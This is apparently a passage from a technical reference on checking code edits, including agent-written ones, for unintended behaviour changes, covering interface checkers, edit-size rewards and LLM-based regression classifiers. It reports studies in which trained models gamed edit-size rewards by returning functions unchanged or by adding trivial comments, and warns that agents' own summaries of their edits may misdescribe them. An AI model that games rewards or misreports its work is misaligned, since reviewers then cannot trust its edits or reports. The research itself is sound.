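| `parse_price` disappears. | High |
| `order_total` loses its optional parameter `tax`, as in edit D. | High |
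| `order_total` gains a required parameter `currency`. | High |
| `tax` loses its default value, so every caller must supply it. | High |
| A class loses one of its base classes. | High |
| Any breaking change affects only private names. | Low |

Some of the rules are debatable. If an edit changed the default from `tax=0.2` to `tax=0.25`, every call that leaves out the tax would still run, but the order of 10.00 and 5.00 would come to 18.75 instead of 18.0. AexPy grades a changed default as a medium risk only in a method, a function that belongs to an object. *Checking APIs*, the manual page for another Python checker, Griffe, lists it as a breakage in plain functions too, and warns that such changes are hard to notice because nothing crashes.

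Good evidence supports Griffe's stricter rule. Chen, Bi and colleagues describe a study that found 93 breaking changes to default values in three Python libraries for data analysis, 77 of them in scikit-learn. When scikit-learn changed one default in a classifier, the accuracy of an example program rose from 0.05 to 0.82. The change was an improvement in this case, but it altered the program's results without any edit to the program's own code.

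Griffe also warns about reordered parameters. If `greet(prefix, name)` becomes `greet(name, prefix)`, the call `greet("hello", "world")` prints "world hello" without an error. Defaults and parameter order are where an interface check can catch changes in results as well as crashes.

Library developers who follow *semantic versioning*, or SemVer, choose version numbers by compatibility. A breaking change to version 2.3.1 makes it 3.0.0, a compatible addition makes it 2.4.0, and a compatible fix makes it 2.3.2. Users can tell from the number whether the developers meant to break anything, so a checker can treat a break in 2.4.0 as a likely accident. But *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild* found that almost half of the breaking changes that affected users violated this convention. Also, a single edit inside a project usually has no version number.

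### AexPy and Python packages

AexPy unpacks both versions of a package, extracts a description of each interface, matches their items and grades the differences, and writes a report. Extraction is the hardest step because a Python package often offers the same function under several names. For example, a package might define `parse_price` in an inner file and also make it available at the top level. If an edit removes that second name, the function still exists, but programs that import it from the top level fail. AexPy therefore has separate rules for these *aliases*.

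To find the aliases, AexPy loads the package and inspects the resulting objects, a technique called reflection. It gets further type information from Mypy, which infers types from source text. Loading a Python module executes its top-level statements, so AexPy does run some code, but it doesn't have to call the package's functions or invent inputs for them.

According to Chen, Bi and colleagues, AexPy found 86.9% of a set of known breaking changes (its *recall*), and 93.5% of its warnings were correct (its *precision*). Both percentages measure how well AexPy recognizes changes to an interface and exclude changes in behavior such as edit B.

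### cargo-semver-checks and Rust

In a statically typed language, the source code declares the type of every parameter and result, and the compiler rejects calls that don't match. This gives a checker much more to compare. The Rust tool cargo-semver-checks reads the documentation that Rust's tools generate for each version of a *crate* (a Rust package). It then runs queries called lints, each of which looks for one kind of violation, such as the removal of a public type.

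Even an addition to a Rust library can break programs that use it. Suppose a library defines a payment as either `Card` or `Cash`, and a shop's program has a branch for each. If the library adds `Voucher`, the program no longer compiles, because Rust requires a branch for every possibility unless the library's developers have marked the type as open to additions. Few people would notice this problem from the one-line diff.

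In *semver violations are common better tooling is the answer*, Nowak and Gruevski report running the tool in 2023 on 14,389 minor and patch releases, which should never break anything, from the 1,000 most downloaded crates. They found at least one violation in 464 of the releases (3.22%) and in 172 of the crates. The maintainers they contacted confirmed the findings, and most hadn't known about them. A few had broken the interface deliberately, for example to withdraw something they had made public by mistake.

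For each violation, Nowak and Gruevski generated a *witness*, a small program that compiles with the old version and fails with the new one. Using witnesses and manual checks, they verified 3,062 violations, fewer than a quarter of the tool's raw reports. They discarded the other reports, about 10,000, as wrong or inconclusive. More than 6,000 of those concerned items that other programs can use but aren't supposed to, because developers had hidden them from the documentation.

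The tool has since grown from 57 lints at the end of 2023 to 242, according to *cargo semver checks 2025 year in review*. It still misses some obvious breaks, such as a parameter that changes from a whole number to a string, because the lints can't yet compare types in general. It also raises false alarms when an item comes from another crate. The Rust Project, which develops the language, gives the example of a function that moves to a second crate while the first still offers it under the old name. The tool reports a break even though existing calls still work.

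### Breaking changes by agents and by people

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared how often coding agents and people change interfaces in ways that could break other code. The study started with 7,191 pull requests by agents and 1,402 by humans, all from Python projects on GitHub with at least 100 stars. Keeping only five kinds of task left 4,798 by agents and 1,026 by humans. The study also excluded tests and examples.

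AexPy needs two complete versions of a package, but Ferdous and colleagues had only diffs, so they wrote their own detector. It reconstructs the code before and after each changed block, parses both, and looks for 17 patterns taken from AexPy. It analyzes one file patch (the changes that one commit makes to one file) at a time.

The detector found potential breaking changes in 805 of the agents' 23,333 patches (3.45%) and in 2,733 of the humans' 36,991 (7.40%). Counted by pull request, the shares were 11.3% and 21.18%. The result depends on the task:

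| Task | Agents' patches | Humans' patches |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents had the higher rate in refactoring, chores and performance work. Ferdous and colleagues count performance work as building rather than maintenance, so the contrast in their title doesn't fit all five tasks.

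The refactoring figures are most relevant to unintended changes, but refactoring also includes a lot of deliberate renaming and moving. A detector that looks at one changed block at a time may also mistake a function moved to another file for a deleted one.

The lower overall rate is weak evidence that agents are more careful. The human pull requests averaged about 36 of these patches each, compared with about five for the agents, so people were probably making larger changes, some of which may have required a new interface. The agents are also from 2025 or earlier.

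Two of the researchers each checked the same 94 of the 3,538 detections by hand. One confirmed 90 and the other 88, so the detector usually recognizes its patterns correctly, but this check doesn't measure how many breaking changes it misses. The detector also counts some functions that outside code can't call because they are defined inside other functions.

### Requested breaks and unused functions

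A break in the interface may be what the user wanted, but the checker still reports a requested renaming of `tax` as a high-risk change. Ferdous and colleagues compared code only with other code, not with the request, so their figures of 3.45% and 7.40% combine deliberate redesigns and accidents in unknown proportions.

The figures also do not show whether anyone used the interface that changed. Ferdous and colleagues acknowledge that some of the affected functions may have had no users, but follow the convention of counting every such change as breaking. Ochoa Venegas (2023) argues in the thesis *Break the Code?* that breaking changes are not harmful in themselves and that developers should assess their impact before deciding. Ochoa Venegas found that breaking changes in Java libraries affected only a few of the projects that depended on them.

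Ochoa Venegas built two tools to make that assessment. Maracas compares two versions of a Java library and looks for code in other projects that uses what changed. BreakBot does the same for each pull request and adds the result to the review. Chen, Bi and colleagues report that it can analyze 13 such projects in two minutes.

A search of the shop's own code for calls that write `tax=` would show whether removing `tax` is harmful, if nobody outside the shop uses the order module. The developers of a public library can't search all the code that depends on it, so they have more reason to treat every removal as harmful.

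### Interfaces that exist only at runtime

Python and JavaScript programs can create functions, attach them to objects or replace them while running. Griffe normally reads source text, but according to its documentation, this can't capture every such change. In those cases, Griffe can import the module and inspect the objects it contains, as AexPy does.

Missing types are a bigger problem. `parse_price` doesn't declare that `s` must be a string, so its parameter list doesn't show whether it was acceptable for edit A to drop support for numbers. One tool for JavaScript tried to infer the types by examining running programs. Chen, Bi and colleagues report that it detected 14 of 176 breaking changes.

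Python projects don't agree on what is public. According to Griffe's manual, each project defines its own public API, and the underscore prefix is only a convention. If a colleague's program imports a function named `_round_total`, an edit that removes the function will break that program, but a checker that follows the convention will not report the removal as a serious problem.

A parameter can also accept options that the public interface doesn't show. In one npm package, the `auth` setting used to support a login method called netrc. The developers removed that support but kept the setting, so programs that relied on netrc failed to log in although the interface had not changed.

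### Behavior that nobody promised

Callers often depend on undocumented details. The Java library jsoup, which processes web pages, changed how one method writes special characters. The method kept its name, parameters and return type, but tests failed in programs that expected the old output.

Chen, Bi and colleagues cite a study of 296 changes of this kind in Java libraries. In 54.7% of them, a method returned something different, and in 35.5% it raised different errors or stopped raising one, as `parse_price` does after edit B. The developers had documented only 82 of the 296. An interface checker would detect none of these changes, but running both versions on the same inputs can expose them.

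A language model that reads the diff is not limited to names and parameters. *Can You Trust AI Code?* (2026) presents PyCoReX, an agent that looks for breaking changes in individual commits and explains what it finds. Its developers tested it with 12 models on 211 changed files, each from a commit that had led to a complaint on GitHub about a breaking change. They scored it by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

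F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is high only if precision and recall are both high. PyCoReX scored 86.8% on syntactic breaking changes, which alter the interface, and 60% on semantic ones, which alter behavior. If precision and recall were equal, the 60% would mean that the agent missed four in ten semantic breaks and that four in ten of its warnings about them were wrong. Since every file came from a commit that had broken something, the scores are also little help in estimating how often the agent would raise a false alarm on ordinary edits.

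So the model was much better at the part of the task that fixed rules can already do quickly. The model can still be useful for semantic breaks, which the rules never flag.

### A cheap first filter

Defenders of interface comparison can concede these objections and reply that they meant it as one check among several. The comparison takes almost no compute, needs no knowledge of the program, and finds breaks that tests miss because no test calls the function in the affected way. It is therefore sensible to run it on every edit before slower checks, or even to use it as a gate during model training.

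*REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to refactor Java files and checks for changes to the public interface. The system gives the model a list of the public methods to keep, then compares the methods after refactoring. The researchers gave the same 150 files to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, both through this system and with a direct request that also asked them to preserve the public interface. The models removed fewer public methods when they worked through the system, but still removed some.

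The final comparison probably contributed little, because the system recorded failed checks without sending the code back for another full attempt. The earlier planning and more detailed instructions are a more likely explanation. Waseem and colleagues also caution that passing these checks doesn't prove the behavior is the same, and recommend compiling, testing and reviewing each file before using it.

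A warning from an interface checker can make the next check more precise. For edit D, the warning identifies the function and the missing parameter, which is enough to write a witness like those Nowak and Gruevski generated for Rust. The call `order_total([], tax=0.1)` returns 0.0 with the old version and raises an error with the new one.

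## The case for measuring the size of the diff

If a patch for `parse_price` changes one line of the order module, the text of the other six lines stays the same. Their behavior can still change if they depend on the new line, as `order_total` does, but nobody has to search them for new mistakes. People who favor measuring diff size argue that leaving code alone is the simplest safeguard against unintended changes.

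Measuring diff size also requires less than any other check. It uses only the two versions of the text, without tests, inputs or an oracle, so it works in any language and even on code that doesn't compile. It gives every attempt a graded score, whereas a test suite may give eight different patches the same pass.

Older research also supports measuring the size of the diff. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* cites findings that the size of a change predicted defects and that larger changes took reviewers longer.

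### Excess edit distance

A raw count of changed lines penalizes large requests, because a new feature needs more text than a typo fix. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the bugs themselves, with one or two small changes to each function, such as turning `<` into `<=` or shifting an index by one. The smallest repair is then to reverse those changes, which takes at most two tokens in 91.8% of the tasks.

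They measure an edit by its Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. Dividing by the token count of the longer version gives a number d between 0 and 1. If C is the corrupted program, G the known repair and M the model's repair, then:

excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

An excess of zero means the model changed as much code as the known repair did, and a positive value means it changed more.

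The same calculation works for the order module if edit A stands in for the known repair. Edit C could look like this:

```python
def parse_price(s):
    digits = ""
    for ch in s:
        if ch != ",":
            digits += ch
    return float(digits)

def order_total(items, tax=0.2):
    subtotal = 0.0
    for price in items:
        subtotal += parse_price(price)
    rate = 1 + tax
    result = subtotal * rate
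    return result
```

| | Tokens changed | Tokens in the longer version | d | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A (deletes commas) | 7 | 50 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Edit B (empty price gives 0.0) | 9 | 52 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Edit C (full rewrite) | 32 | 63 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Edit D (`tax` renamed) | 9 | 50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Developers' judgments agree closely with this measure. Zhu and colleagues showed three developers 100 pairs of repairs that passed the tests, without saying which model had written them. When the developers reached a preference, they considered the repair with the smaller excess more faithful to the original in 96.9% of cases and easier to review in 94.8%. *PAFT* (2026), which describes another method for training models to preserve code, also found that edit distance was the best automatic predictor of how reviewers rate a patch.

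However, these judgments concern the text of the code. The developers judged which patch better preserved the original implementation, but they were not asked to find inputs on which the two versions behave differently. A large excess also doesn't always mean an unnecessary edit. When one annotator checked 100 repairs with a high excess, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and four were unclear.

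### Do larger edits change more behavior?

The figure of 34.7% from the start of this reference comes from the 530 repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 compared each repair with the known one and assigned labels. One label, "contract drift", covers changes to outputs, side effects or the data that a function modifies. In one task, a function recorded CPU measurements in a file, one per line. The repair fixed the planted bugs and passed the tests, but it wrote all the measurements as a single JSON array, which would break any program that reads the file line by line.

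A sample of only large edits can't show whether large edits are riskier than small ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 label all 8,195 repairs that passed the tests, including the 530 again:

| Excess edit distance | Repairs | Share with contract drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 2,644 | 1.6% |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 1,432 | 17.9% |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.3 | 2,083 | 29.3% |
| Above 0.3, below 0.5 | 1,506 | 32.9% |
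| 0.5 or more | 530 | 36.4% |

This is the best evidence for diff size as a proxy for behavior. Repairs no larger than the known one almost never changed other behavior, and the share that did rises with every step in size. Most of the rise comes early, though, and once a repair has an excess above 0.1, making it several times larger adds only a few percentage points.

The table also shows how well diff size would work as a check. Flagging every repair with an excess above 0.3 would produce 2,036 warnings, about a third of them for repairs with contract drift, and would miss 57% of the repairs that have it. Flagging any excess above zero would catch 97% of them, but 72% of the warnings would be false alarms. Diff size can therefore identify repairs that are probably safe, but it is poor at picking out the harmful ones among the rest.

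The labels are uncertain because GPT-5.5 assigned them by reading the diffs, without running the code. When five models labeled the same 500 repairs, they agreed less on contract drift than on any other category (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A longer diff also gives a model more places to suspect a change.

The link between size and behavior looks weaker in whole projects. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* examined 6,728 successful patches for SWE-bench Verified from 18 models. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. Outside test files, the ratio was only 1.09.

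To find unnecessary code, the researchers reverted one piece of a patch at a time and reran the task's tests. On average, 11% of a patch's pieces could each be reverted without making a test fail. The researchers then ran extra inputs through these pieces and found that 89% changed behavior, for example by raising or suppressing an error on nearby inputs, much as edit B does. This supports the general worry about extra code, although some of the changes may be wanted. A third of the developers' own pieces of code were also unnecessary for passing the tests.

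The size of a changed piece of code did not help identify code that the developers would probably not have written. The researchers looked for pieces outside every function the developers had touched, and scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random piece of this kind above a random other piece. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranking pieces by size scored 0.478, while reverting each piece and running the tests scored 0.718.

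### Edit size as a reward

Text-based rewards were attractive at first because running real projects during training took a lot of resources. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on GitHub pull requests without executing any code. The reward was the textual similarity between the model's patch and the developers' patch, from 0 to 1, or −1 if the answer had the wrong format. The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a good result for its size at the time.

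That reward measures closeness to a known answer, so it doesn't give full credit to a correct fix that looks different. It also penalizes edit B only lightly, because B's changed line is more than 90% similar to edit A's. Excess edit distance uses the known answer only to determine how large an edit should be, and the tests check whether the edit is correct.

Rewarding correctness alone can make over-editing worse. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to repair code with a reward only for passing tests. As training went on, the models fixed more bugs but also rewrote more code, until the number of changed lines exceeded 60% of the original program's length.

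An easier remedy is to ask the model to preserve the original code. When Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request, the average excess of frontier models fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. But this may not carry over to larger tasks. *Refine After Generation* (2026) compared program-repair systems and found that those explicitly instructed to keep patches minimal produced patches about as large as those from systems without such instructions.

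For training, Zhu and colleagues gave each attempt this reward:

- 0.1 − excess edit distance, if the repair passes the tests
- −0.2, if it fails or Python can't parse it

The two cases meet at an excess of 0.3. Beyond that, a correct repair scores lower than a failed one. With edit A as the known repair and the three tests from the first section, the order module's edits would score as follows:

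| | Passes the three tests | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Edit A | Yes | 0.10 |
| Edit B | Yes | 0.07 |
| Edit D | Yes | 0.06 |
| Code returned untouched | No | −0.20 |
| Edit C | Yes | −0.27 |

Edit C does everything the user asked and changes no other behavior, yet it scores lower than doing nothing.

On the other hand, the reward does distinguish edit B from edit A. In the earlier group of six attempts with edit A and two with edit B, it would produce the same advantages as adding a fourth test that checks the empty string, without anyone having to think of that case. This is because GRPO divides even a small gap in reward by the group's standard deviation.

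### What the training achieved

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 4,141 corrupted programs and tested it on kinds of bugs that weren't in the training data.

| Reward | Pass rate | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests only | 0.735 | 0.189 |
| Small edits only | 0.775 | 0.070 |
| Both | 0.782 | 0.050 |

Adding edit size to the reward cut the excess by almost three quarters without lowering the pass rate. The second row is surprising because a reward for small edits alone might be expected to teach a model to do nothing. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to how they built the data, in which a correct repair is nearly always tiny. Correct edits wouldn't be so consistently small if the request were for a new feature.

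Imitation worked much worse than reinforcement learning. A model trained to copy the minimal repairs passed 93.2% of tasks with familiar kinds of bugs but only 45.8% of tasks with new kinds. It also lost 14.9 percentage points on a general coding benchmark, while the model trained with the full reward gained 0.6.

The preference for small edits carried over to Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs, although the training had used only Python. The 4B model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, and that of a 14B model fell from 0.105 to 0.074. Pass rates barely changed, going from 7.4% to 7.0% for the 4B model and from 14.9% to 14.5% for the 14B model. Because the models repaired so few bugs, little can be inferred from the edit sizes about how they would handle the bugs they couldn't fix.

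Ke and colleagues got a similar result without needing a known repair for each bug. They compared the correct attempts in a group and slightly reduced the reward for those with larger edits, but only once enough of the group was correct. On Python bugs, a 7B model trained this way passed the tests with an edit no larger than the reference fix in 81.6% of attempts, compared with 47.4% after training on correctness alone. The overall pass rate was also slightly higher, at 91.2% compared with 89.8%.

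One example suggests why small edits can help correctness. A function was supposed to round halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15, but it rounded them toward zero. The model trained only on correctness rewrote the function, but the new version still rounded −14.5 to −14. The model trained with the edit penalty swapped `floor` and `ceil`, which fixed both cases.

*BoostAPR* (2026) uses another variant, which adds a capped penalty for diff size to the test results.

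### CROCODIL and requests for new behavior

Those experiments mostly concern small bugs with small fixes. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah et al., 2026) instead uses changes from real pull requests to Rust projects, where the request may call for new behavior. Several models first wrote their own versions of existing functions, and then each model edited all the versions. Four open models usually changed more of the code when another model had written it, apparently because they rewrote it in their own style.

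To discourage this, Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B with a reward that multiplies two scores:

reward = similarity × execution

similarity = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × D_model / D_developer)

Here D is (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1), so the developers' own edit sets the expected size. The execution score adds three parts:

- 0.2 if the code compiles
- up to 0.4 for the share of previously passing tests that still pass
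- up to 0.4 for the share of previously failing tests that now pass

The second part checks for regressions, so this reward combines diff size with a measure of behavior. Because the scores are multiplied, an edit that breaks everything gets a reward of zero, no matter how small it is.

The training cut edits to half their previous size or less, by a measure that adjusts for the size of each task. On functions written by a Qwen model, the average edit fell from 413 changed characters to 233. The share of edits that compiled rose from 32.7% to 41.5%, and the share that passed every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. Results also improved on code by three other models, but on Olmo's own code the share that passed every test fell from 24.1% to 20.3%.

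Much of the reduction came from tasks that at least one version of the model failed. On the Qwen functions that both the original and the trained model edited successfully, the average edit fell only from 93 characters to 74.

The trained model also returned the function unchanged in 19.94% of cases, which the reward helps explain. If an untouched function still compiles and passes its old tests, its execution score is 0.6 and its similarity score is almost 1, so its reward is about 0.6. A perfect edit the same size as the developers' gets 0.75. If D is more than about twice the developers' value, even a perfect edit gets less than 0.6. An edit reaches that point when it changes about 1.4 times as many characters and 1.4 times as many lines as the developers did.

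Zhong and colleagues saw the effect most clearly in renamings that the model had to carry through the code. In one task, the model should have replaced the type `LexError` with `Reject`, but it kept the old return type and made an unrelated change. The original model had completed the replacement.

Rewarding a model for making more edits causes the opposite problem. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a bonus for answers with several separate edits, which led the model to add trivial comments.

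### Small edits that change behavior

Critics of diff size as a measure can point to edits B and C, because the short edit makes items free and the long one does no harm. Even a one-token edit can cause harm, for example by raising the default tax rate.

The reward ranked edit A above edit B only because edit B happened to be longer. Sometimes the safer edit is the longer one. If callers may pass numbers to `parse_price`, edit A breaks the call `parse_price(5)`, and this version keeps it working:

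```python
    return float(str(s).replace(",", ""))
```

It takes three more tokens than edit A. If the tests use only strings, both versions pass, and a reward for small edits gives edit A a higher score despite its regression. The same can happen whenever preserving old behavior takes extra code, such as a special case for existing callers or an update to a second function that depends on the first.

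A defender can answer that such cases are exceptions, and that a model which changes less will usually break less. The figures on contract drift make this plausible. If the relationship in that table still held after training, lowering the average excess from 0.189 to 0.050 might reduce the share of repairs with contract drift from roughly three in ten to two in ten. But the models in that table were not trained to minimize edit distance, and such training could remove harmless rewriting first and leave short, harmful changes like edit B in place.

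None of these training studies measured unintended behavior changes in the trained model's edits. Zhu et al. and Ke et al. reported test results and edit sizes. Zhong et al. included previously passing tests in the reward, but their published pass rates combine these tests with tests of the new behavior, so a drop in regressions wouldn't be visible. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* ran extra inputs through unnecessary code, but it studied only existing models.

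The closest result comes from *AiXapply* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, November 2026), which trained a 4B model to merge a given code snippet into a file without altering anything else. The reward starts at 1 and loses 0.25 for each wrong line inside the region the snippet covers and 0.35 for each changed line outside it. Before training, 34.9% of the merged files were wrong, and changes outside the region accounted for 56.8% of the errors. After training, those figures fell to 6.2% and 36.2%.

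Jiang and colleagues caution that a smaller share of the errors doesn't by itself prove that there were fewer such changes. Multiplying the shares by the error rates suggests that they did fall, from about 20% of files to about 2%. However, a second model that only imitated correct merges did equally well, so the penalty may not explain the drop. The study also counted changes in the text without checking whether they altered behavior, and the snippet already specified the edit. A direct test would collect a model's edits before and after it learns to make smaller ones, then run the old and new code for each edit on the same inputs.

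## Can a check tell an unintended change from the requested one?

Running the old and new code on the same inputs reveals differences in behavior, but users usually wanted most of them. Pradel hand-labeled 164 differences from real pull requests and found that 139 were intended and 25 were unintended. A check that reported every difference as a mistake would have been wrong in 85% of these cases.

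To tell an unintended change from the requested one, a check needs some record of what the user wanted. Researchers have taken this from the text of the request, the type of task, explicit statements of what may change, or a known correct patch.

### Reading the request with a language model

Pradel's tool, Testora, uses the text that developers already write for a pull request. It skips pull requests that change only tests or documentation, and those that change more than three main source files.

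For each remaining pull request, Testora prompts a model with the diff and the names of the changed functions, and asks for ten ordinary usage examples and ten corner cases. It does this twice, once with the full diff and once with only the changes to the main source code, because a slightly different prompt yields different tests. This produces up to 40 short programs, many of which print what the library returns. Testora drops any that call private functions and has the model fix missing imports and variables.

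It then runs each program on the old and the new version of the project. If the outputs differ, Testora takes four more steps:

1. It discards the program if both versions raised an error, since the program probably misuses the library.
2. It runs the program again on both versions and discards it if the difference disappears.
3. It deletes lines from the end of the program, one at a time, for as long as the difference remains.
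4. It runs the shortened program on the project's latest version and discards it if the developers have changed the behavior again since.

Finally, a model receives the text of the pull request, the diff, the shortened program, both outputs and the documentation of the functions involved. It answers five questions and writes out its reasoning before each answer:

- Is the difference noteworthy, or just a matter of wording or formatting?
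- Does it probably come from randomness?
- Does the program use only public functions?
- Does it pass inputs that the documentation allows?
- Does the difference match what the developer intended?

Testora reports a difference only if all five answers point to a real, unintended change.

The SciPy pull request from the first section changed the result of `differential_entropy` from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The model classified the difference as unintended, on the grounds that adding support for an array interface should not change the entropy of the same fourteen numbers.

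Another SciPy pull request changed the result of `logsumexp` from 3.4076059644443806 to 3.40760596444438. It was titled as a precision improvement, so the model classified the difference as intended. Without the pull requests' titles, a checker would have little basis for treating the two changes differently except their size.

Pradel ran Testora on batches of pull requests from four Python projects. Thirteen of the 19 regressions it found were still in the latest versions, and Pradel reported them. By March 2025, the developers had confirmed ten and fixed eight.

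### How often the verdict is right

Pradel used the 164 labeled differences to compare the five questions with a single question about whether the difference was intended.

| Model | One question: precision | One question: recall | Five questions: precision | Five questions: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 91% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 72% | 69% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% | 45% | 50% | 55% |

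With five questions, GPT-4o-mini found 15 of the 25 unintended changes and raised about 11 false alarms. The extra questions more than doubled its precision, but a single wrong answer makes it miss a regression. If a model answered each question correctly for 90% of regressions, and its mistakes were independent, it would report only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of them.

Edit B shows how this can happen. The difference on the empty string is noteworthy, repeatable and unrequested, and it involves a public function. But the model may classify an empty string as an invalid price, and Testora would then drop the difference. A line of documentation specifying an error for anything that isn't a number would make that mistake less likely.

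The three models in the table are old. Le-Cong, Le and colleagues (2026) reran Testora with GPT-5-mini in *PatchGuru*, on 400 pull requests that each changed exactly one function. Only seven of Testora's 22 warnings were correct, a precision of 32%.

This doesn't have to mean that GPT-5-mini is a worse judge, because precision also depends on how common unintended changes are. On the labeled set, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged about 8% of the intended differences. If only 5% of all differences were unintended, instead of 15%, the same error rates would give:

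precision = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.08) ≈ 28%

Most edits by a competent model probably contain few regressions, so a classifier that looks adequate on a labeled set may produce mostly false alarms in daily use.

Hu and colleagues got a better result with the same classifier. It flagged seven of the 70 pull requests described earlier and was right about five of them. It judged 248 of the 576 tests that showed a difference. Developers had already found and fixed two of the five regressions without the classifier. Nobody inspected the 63 pull requests it did not flag, so the experiment gives no estimate of recall. The precision of 71% is also very uncertain because it is based on only seven warnings.

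Executing the code still seems to help a model judge whether a change was intended. Le-Cong and colleagues also used the same GPT-5-mini to run the review feature of OpenAI's Codex, which mainly reasons about the code. On 40 randomly chosen pull requests, it issued 23 warnings, two of which were correct.

In an ordinary pull request, the description comes from the person who wanted the change, but a coding agent often describes its own edit. If the agent's description mentioned that empty prices now count as zero, a classifier that relied on it might label edit B as intended. The classifier should therefore get the user's original request and treat the agent's summary as part of what it has to check.

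### Asking the person who wanted the change

The most direct way to learn what a change was meant to do is to ask the person who requested it. Becker and colleagues asked engineers at Meta about the 41 differences described earlier, but far more had come up than people could examine. They therefore had several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, rate how likely each failing test was to show an unexpected change. Discarding the lowest-rated tests cut the manual work by about 70%.

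The judges were right about more than 98% of the failures they dismissed most confidently, but Becker and colleagues point out that nearly all the failures were false alarms. A judge that dismissed every failure would also have scored well. The researchers believe no real fault was missed, though they didn't check every discarded test.

The form of the question also affects how quickly an engineer can answer it. An engineer can tell within seconds whether an expression that used to be true should now be false, but needs far longer to decide whether some elements of a large data structure should appear in a new order. Becker and colleagues therefore describe the changed behavior first and show the test code only if the engineer is surprised. They also give higher priority to differences that are easy to dismiss, because a false alarm about those wastes less of the engineer's time.

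This works for a reviewer who sees a few differences a day, but a training run produces thousands of attempts, too many for anyone to answer questions about each one.

### Accidental fixes

Eleven of the 30 pull requests that Testora correctly flagged had accidentally fixed a bug. One was meant to make `DataFrame.groupby` faster in pandas. The old version raised an error when counting the groups in a column with a missing value, and the new version returned the correct count. Another, a "minor refactor" in marshmallow, corrected the output of a helper function.

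Le-Cong and colleagues found the same pattern with their tool. In seven of its 24 correct warnings, the new behavior was desirable and the pull request description was inaccurate. They call these documentation bugs.

Maintainers may want to mention an accidental fix in the release notes or copy it to older versions, so it is useful to know about. But accidental fixes also make "unintended" a poor substitute for "harmful". At least nine of Pradel's 30 findings came from attempts to make code faster, and these include four regressions and five accidental fixes. Since both came from the same kind of request, the request isn't enough to tell them apart. Someone has to know whether the old behavior was right.

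### Letting the type of task decide

Some requests, such as pure refactorings, permit no change in behavior on any input, so nobody has to interpret the request to know that a difference is unintended. Meta's rules apply this standard to refactorings and to the removal of dead code. They also treat a change in existing behavior as suspicious when the engineer only wanted to add something, such as logging.

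The same rule suits most performance work. It would have flagged all nine of those pull requests without a classifier, if a test exposed the difference. But it needs a tolerance for rounding, since faster numerical code often changes the last digits.

*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) applies a similar rule to security fixes. A vulnerability in its data is an input that makes a C or C++ program crash or misuse memory. The fix may change what happens on such inputs, but on every other input the fixed program must behave as the old one did. In the first section's terms, R is the set of inputs on which the old program crashes.

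One example comes from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. Some file names contained a number that pointed past the end of a table, which made the program write to memory it didn't own. The developers added a check on the number. A faulty alternative patch rejected every name that converted to a number, valid or not. It stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, but the program no longer created any of the files. Running the old program and the incorrectly patched one on a single valid name reveals the problem.

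Sarker and Lahiri tested the idea on 385 patches that stopped the original crash. Of these, 134 were the developers' patches or equivalent ones, and 251 were faulty versions made by altering the developers' patches. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested inputs on which the old program shouldn't crash. Running the patched programs on these inputs and looking only for crashes or failed builds exposed 6% of the faulty patches. Comparing the values that the affected function wrote in the old and patched programs exposed 64%.

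The comparison also flagged 18% of the correct patches. Flaws in how the tool compares values explain only 29% of these false alarms. In some of the others, the developers had deliberately changed more than the crashing behavior. One OpenSC fix corrected a condition so that the function returned an error that the old code had ignored. The old code hadn't crashed on the inputs that triggered this error, so the rule counted the improvement as a regression.

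When Sarker and Lahiri also ran each patch on the inputs suggested for the other patches, the share of faulty patches caught rose from 64% to 71%, but false alarms rose from 18% to 30%. If the rule about what may change is slightly wrong, a better search for differences also finds more inputs on which the rule is wrong. In the original setup, requiring a specific explanation of an observable change lowered false alarms from 18% to 13%, while the share of faulty patches caught fell only from 64% to 62%.

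These rates may not apply to real mistakes by coding agents, because all the faulty patches were small alterations of correct ones, such as a reversed condition or an off-by-one limit.

### Writing down what may change

When a request asks for new behavior, a check needs a more precise limit on what may change than "nothing" or "only crashes". PatchGuru, a tool by Le-Cong and colleagues, has a model write this limit as code assertions, based on the text of a pull request. The assertions cover behavior that must stay the same, behavior that must change, and behavior that is entirely new. The tool puts the old and new versions of the changed function into one program and runs the assertions on both.

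For the order module, such a program could look like this, using the function `outcome` from the earlier comparison:

```python
# preserved
for s in ["12.50", "7", "abc", ""]:
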